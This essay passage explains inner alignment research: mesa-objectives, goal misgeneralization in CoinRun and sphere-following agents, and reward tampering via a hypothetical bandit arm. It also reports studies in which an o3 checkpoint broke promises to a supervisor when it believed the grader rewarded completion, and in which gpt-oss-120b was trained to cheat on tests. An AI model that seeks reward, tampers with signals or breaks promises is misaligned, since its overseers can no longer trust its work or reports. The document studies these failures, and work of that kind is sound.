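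More training on red doors would not help. If a mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective, training amounts to choosing

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The base objective O_base scores only the policy π_θ of a network with weights θ. Two networks with different mesa-objectives O_mesa therefore get the same score if they act alike on the training tasks.

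Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. The term applies even to things that don't represent goals, such as a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap. An experiment on behaviour can show that an agent heads for red things, but not that it represents redness as a goal.

None of the meta-RL papers of 2016 to 2018 tested for pseudo-alignment, in which an agent pursues a different goal that happens to earn reward during training. Wang's and Duan's groups changed the bandit problems and mazes between training and testing, but they never ran a test in which two possible goals would lead to different behavior. Agents trained on bandits with correlated arms did worse on independent arms because they had lost skill, and nothing suggested that they were pursuing a different goal.

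### Reward as an input

The outer loop stops when training ends, but a meta-RL agent still receives the reward as an input at every step, and Wang's bandit agents played at chance level without it. Hubinger and colleagues' claim that an agent's actions no longer depend on the base objective after training is therefore only partly true of meta-RL agents.

An agent that sees its reward signal might have the goal of maximizing that signal, or of doing what earned reward in training, which on a bandit means collecting coins. During training the signal matches the coins collected, so both goals lead to the same behavior, which makes it harder to tell which one the agent has. They lead to different behavior only if somebody falsifies the signal.

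On the machine whose left arm pays with probability 0.8 and right arm with probability 0.3, an experimenter could freeze the agent's weights and invert the signal, so that the agent sees a 0 for every coin and a 1 for every miss. The left arm would then seem to pay 20% of the time and the right arm 70%. An agent that settled on the right arm would collect about 30 coins in 100 pulls instead of about 80.

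An agent whose goal is a high signal should choose the right arm. An agent whose goal is coins should choose it too, because the signal is its only evidence about coins and was never wrong in training, so it would falsely infer that the right arm yields the coins. A network that has no goal and applies a stored rule to its record of wins and losses would also choose the right arm. Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2018, in which they altered the prediction error that a frozen network received in place of the reward. The network followed the altered signal, as all three accounts predict.

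A better test would give the agent a second source of evidence that agrees with the signal throughout training, such as a camera pointed at the coin tray. The experimenter would then invert the signal and leave the camera unchanged.

| What guides the agent | Inverted signal, no camera | Inverted signal, accurate camera |
|---|---|---|
| It wants a high signal | Right arm | Right arm |
| It wants coins | Right arm | Left arm, if it trusts the camera |
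| It applies a stored rule | Right arm | Depends on which input the rule uses |

As with the door and its colour, training rewards the use of either the tray or the signal, so a network could end up relying on one, the other or a mixture. The result would show which input controls the network's choices, but it would not establish a goal, because a stored rule that uses only the signal behaves just like an agent that wants a high signal.

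A bandit agent can learn to tamper with its own reward signal whether or not it has a goal. Suppose a new machine has a third arm that pays no coins but sets the reward signal to 1. An agent that tries this arm will probably keep pulling it, because the inner algorithm receives the same signal it would get from an excellent arm. The agent's trainers could prevent this by including such arms in training and counting only real coins in the outer loop, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

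### Coins, keys and a bad guide

The best-known experiment on mismatched goals used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through generated levels to reach a coin. In 2021 Lauro Langosco and others trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles and monsters, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels was enough to make the failure much less common.

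In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting far more than it could use.

The CoinRun agent did not learn within a lifetime, as meta-RL agents do. Its only reward came when it touched the coin, which also ended the level, so it had no chance to learn from its rewards that running right no longer earned reward. An agent with memory and access to its own rewards might notice the mistake and correct it.

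In 2022, Rohin Shah and others at DeepMind described an agent that did not correct its behaviour even though it could observe its rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in a particular order, which it did not know at the start. It received positive rewards for correct visits and negative rewards for incorrect ones. In training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and collected one negative reward after another.

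Of these experiments, this one is closest to the agents of 2016, because the agent adapted within its lifetime, learning a new order each time without any change to its weights. But it learned the order from its partner's movements and made little use of its rewards. The outer loop had put little pressure on it to use rewards, since the partner was a reliable guide during training.

As with the inverted signal, the agent's behaviour fits either a wrong goal or a wrong belief. Its goal may have been to follow its partner, or its goal may have been reward and it wrongly believed that its partner was a good guide. The Bayesian account of Ortega and colleagues allows for the second explanation. If an agent has met only good guides, its prior may contain no bad ones, and then it will not conclude that this guide is bad, however many penalties it receives. In either case, memory and access to the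 reward were not enough to correct the agent's behaviour.

Shah's group also trained an agent that did recover. It harvested trees in a small grid world where trees grew back more slowly the fewer of them were left. The agent first learned to chop as fast as it could and destroyed nearly all the trees, and only later learned to harvest at a sustainable rate. It recovered because training never stopped, so the outer loop kept updating its weights. An agent with frozen weights could not recover this way.

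The same ambiguity can arise inside a prompt, when a model adapts to examples that share a misleading pattern. Shah's group gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking for the values of the unknowns. Every example had two unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for what you need to know" and "always ask something before answering". Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when an expression had none it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?"

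These are single cases, chosen because they went wrong. Brown and Young (2026) studied goal generalisation more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features of the environment as a major influence on how goals generalise, which is consistent with the red-door example.

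### Failures without search

None of the results above requires a mesa-optimizer. The CoinRun agent may have learned little more than to run right and jump over obstacles. Under the strict definition, an agent that does no internal search has no mesa-objective, so it cannot have a misaligned one. Someone could therefore accept all of these results and still doubt that mesa-optimizers are common.

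A simple piece of mathematics supports this reading of the experiments. In biology the *Price equation* describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it also holds for a model in training. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and ω the probability of that answer after an update divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

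ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The second term measures changes in how much of the trait a given answer has. It is zero for any trait that the answer alone determines, so only the covariance remains. A trait therefore spreads if the answers that have it become more probable, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model follows a user's hint on 30% of multiple-choice questions. It is right 75% of the time when it follows the hint and 40% of the time otherwise. An update raises the probability of every right answer by a fifth and lowers the probabilities of wrong answers so that the total stays at one. The share of answers that follow the hint rises from 30% to about 33%, even though the reward depended only on being right. Over many such updates, the model could learn to follow hints even when they are bad.

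Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model with half a billion weights on arithmetic questions of this kind, varying how often the hints were correct from 10% to 90%. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how much wrong hints still swayed the model. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. In a simpler simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers each, traits correlated with good answers became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

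The maze agent's response to redness could spread through its behaviour in the same way, without any search. But the failures matter even if the objection is right. An agent that competently does the wrong thing causes the same trouble whether or not its competence comes from search, and its designers will see nothing wrong in training. Hubinger and colleagues also leave open whether an unsafe objective requires search.

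Such a failure could probably go further in an agent that searches. An agent that has only learned to run right ends up at a wall. The Sokoban agents could plan a route on a board they had never seen, and if they had learned to target the wrong squares, they might have planned equally good routes to those. Nobody has shown a meta-RL agent with both a demonstrated inner search and a mistaken goal.

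### What the grader wants

By 2026 researchers were asking a related question about large language models. Reinforcement learning had become a standard stage in training these models, with an automatic *grader* scoring their answers. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As with the red doors, the two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers distinguished them by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued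 honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used fine-tuning because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in the prompt or take them for a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

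| | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Fine-tuning on the documents made the early version more honest in both conditions, perhaps because the documents mentioned promises so often. The late version broke its promise about as often as before when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but rarely when it believed the opposite.

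Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding evaluations to check whether the late version had become more responsive to the grader in particular or to documents of any kind. Some of the preferences tested were as trivial as using double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the training seems to have strengthened a response to the grader in particular. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 percentage points to 86.

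Late in the run, o3 aimed at what it predicted would be rewarded, which is in one respect the reverse of the CoinRun agent aiming at something other than its reward. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish inner alignment from *outer alignment*, the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intend. If the grader's judgement is the base objective, o3 moved closer to it during the run and further from what its developers intended. This looks more like an outer alignment failure than an inner one.

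That classification is uncertain, though, because a model could satisfy the grader as an end in itself or to protect some other goal. The second case would be deceptive alignment, which is an inner failure. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both cases, and the measurement can't distinguish them.

Reward-seeking language models most closely resemble meta-RL agents in the strategy that training favoured. A bandit agent works out which arm of the current machine pays out and then pulls it, much as a reward-seeking language model works out what the current task's grader rewards and then produces it. The document experiment is also a version of the coin-tray test, since it gives the model separate information about two things that normally agree.

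Wang's agents received a reward after every pull and used it to update their activations, whereas o3 acted on beliefs about the grader that the researchers had put into its weights. In these tests, o3 did not learn from a series of rewards. It had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing beforehand, so it could start this training with a concept of being graded, while the LSTMs started from random weights. The study is good evidence that an outer loop can strengthen a tendency to act on beliefs about reward, but it is not evidence about what goal an inner algorithm has when it learns from rewards in its context.

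In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. The project was small, and Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for the tendency to develop.

### Variety again

One possible reason for o3's drift is the variety of its training tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and others, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

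An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. In each environment the model reasons about its reward with probability p and earns S on average when it does. Otherwise it relies on local habits and earns L. Its expected reward is

J = pS + (1 − p)L.

If p is a sigmoid function of a single adjustable number x, the gradient of J with respect to x is p(1 − p)(S − L). Reward-seeking therefore becomes more common only while it earns more than the local habits, and very slowly if it is rare. With p = 0.001, S = 0.6 and L = 0.3, the gradient is about 0.0003. If L is also a sigmoid function of its own adjustable number, the gradient with respect to that number is about 0.21. The local habits then improve hundreds of times as fast and soon earn as much as reward-seeking, at which point the gradient no longer favours reward-seeking.

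Now suppose there are 1,000 such environments, and that a habit learned in one is useless in the others, while every gain in reward-seeking carries over completely. The push towards reward-seeking adds up to about 0.3 in each environment, while the push towards local habits is still 0.21, so reward-seeking has a chance to win. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to win.

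The argument resembles Hubinger's model of varied mazes, but with reward-seeking instead of search. It also fits the bandit experiments, in which Wang's and Duan's groups varied the machines so that a habit that worked only on some of them, such as "pull left", would not be enough. Similar variety in a language model's training could produce a general habit of finding out what gets rewarded, as a by-product its developers did not want.

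How likely this is depends on assumptions that nobody has yet checked in a large training run. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills do, and it describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic. One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety in training should favour useful general skills as well as unwanted ones, and the toy model can't be used to predict which will grow faster. Even a model that came to aim at success in training wouldn't necessarily aim at reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.
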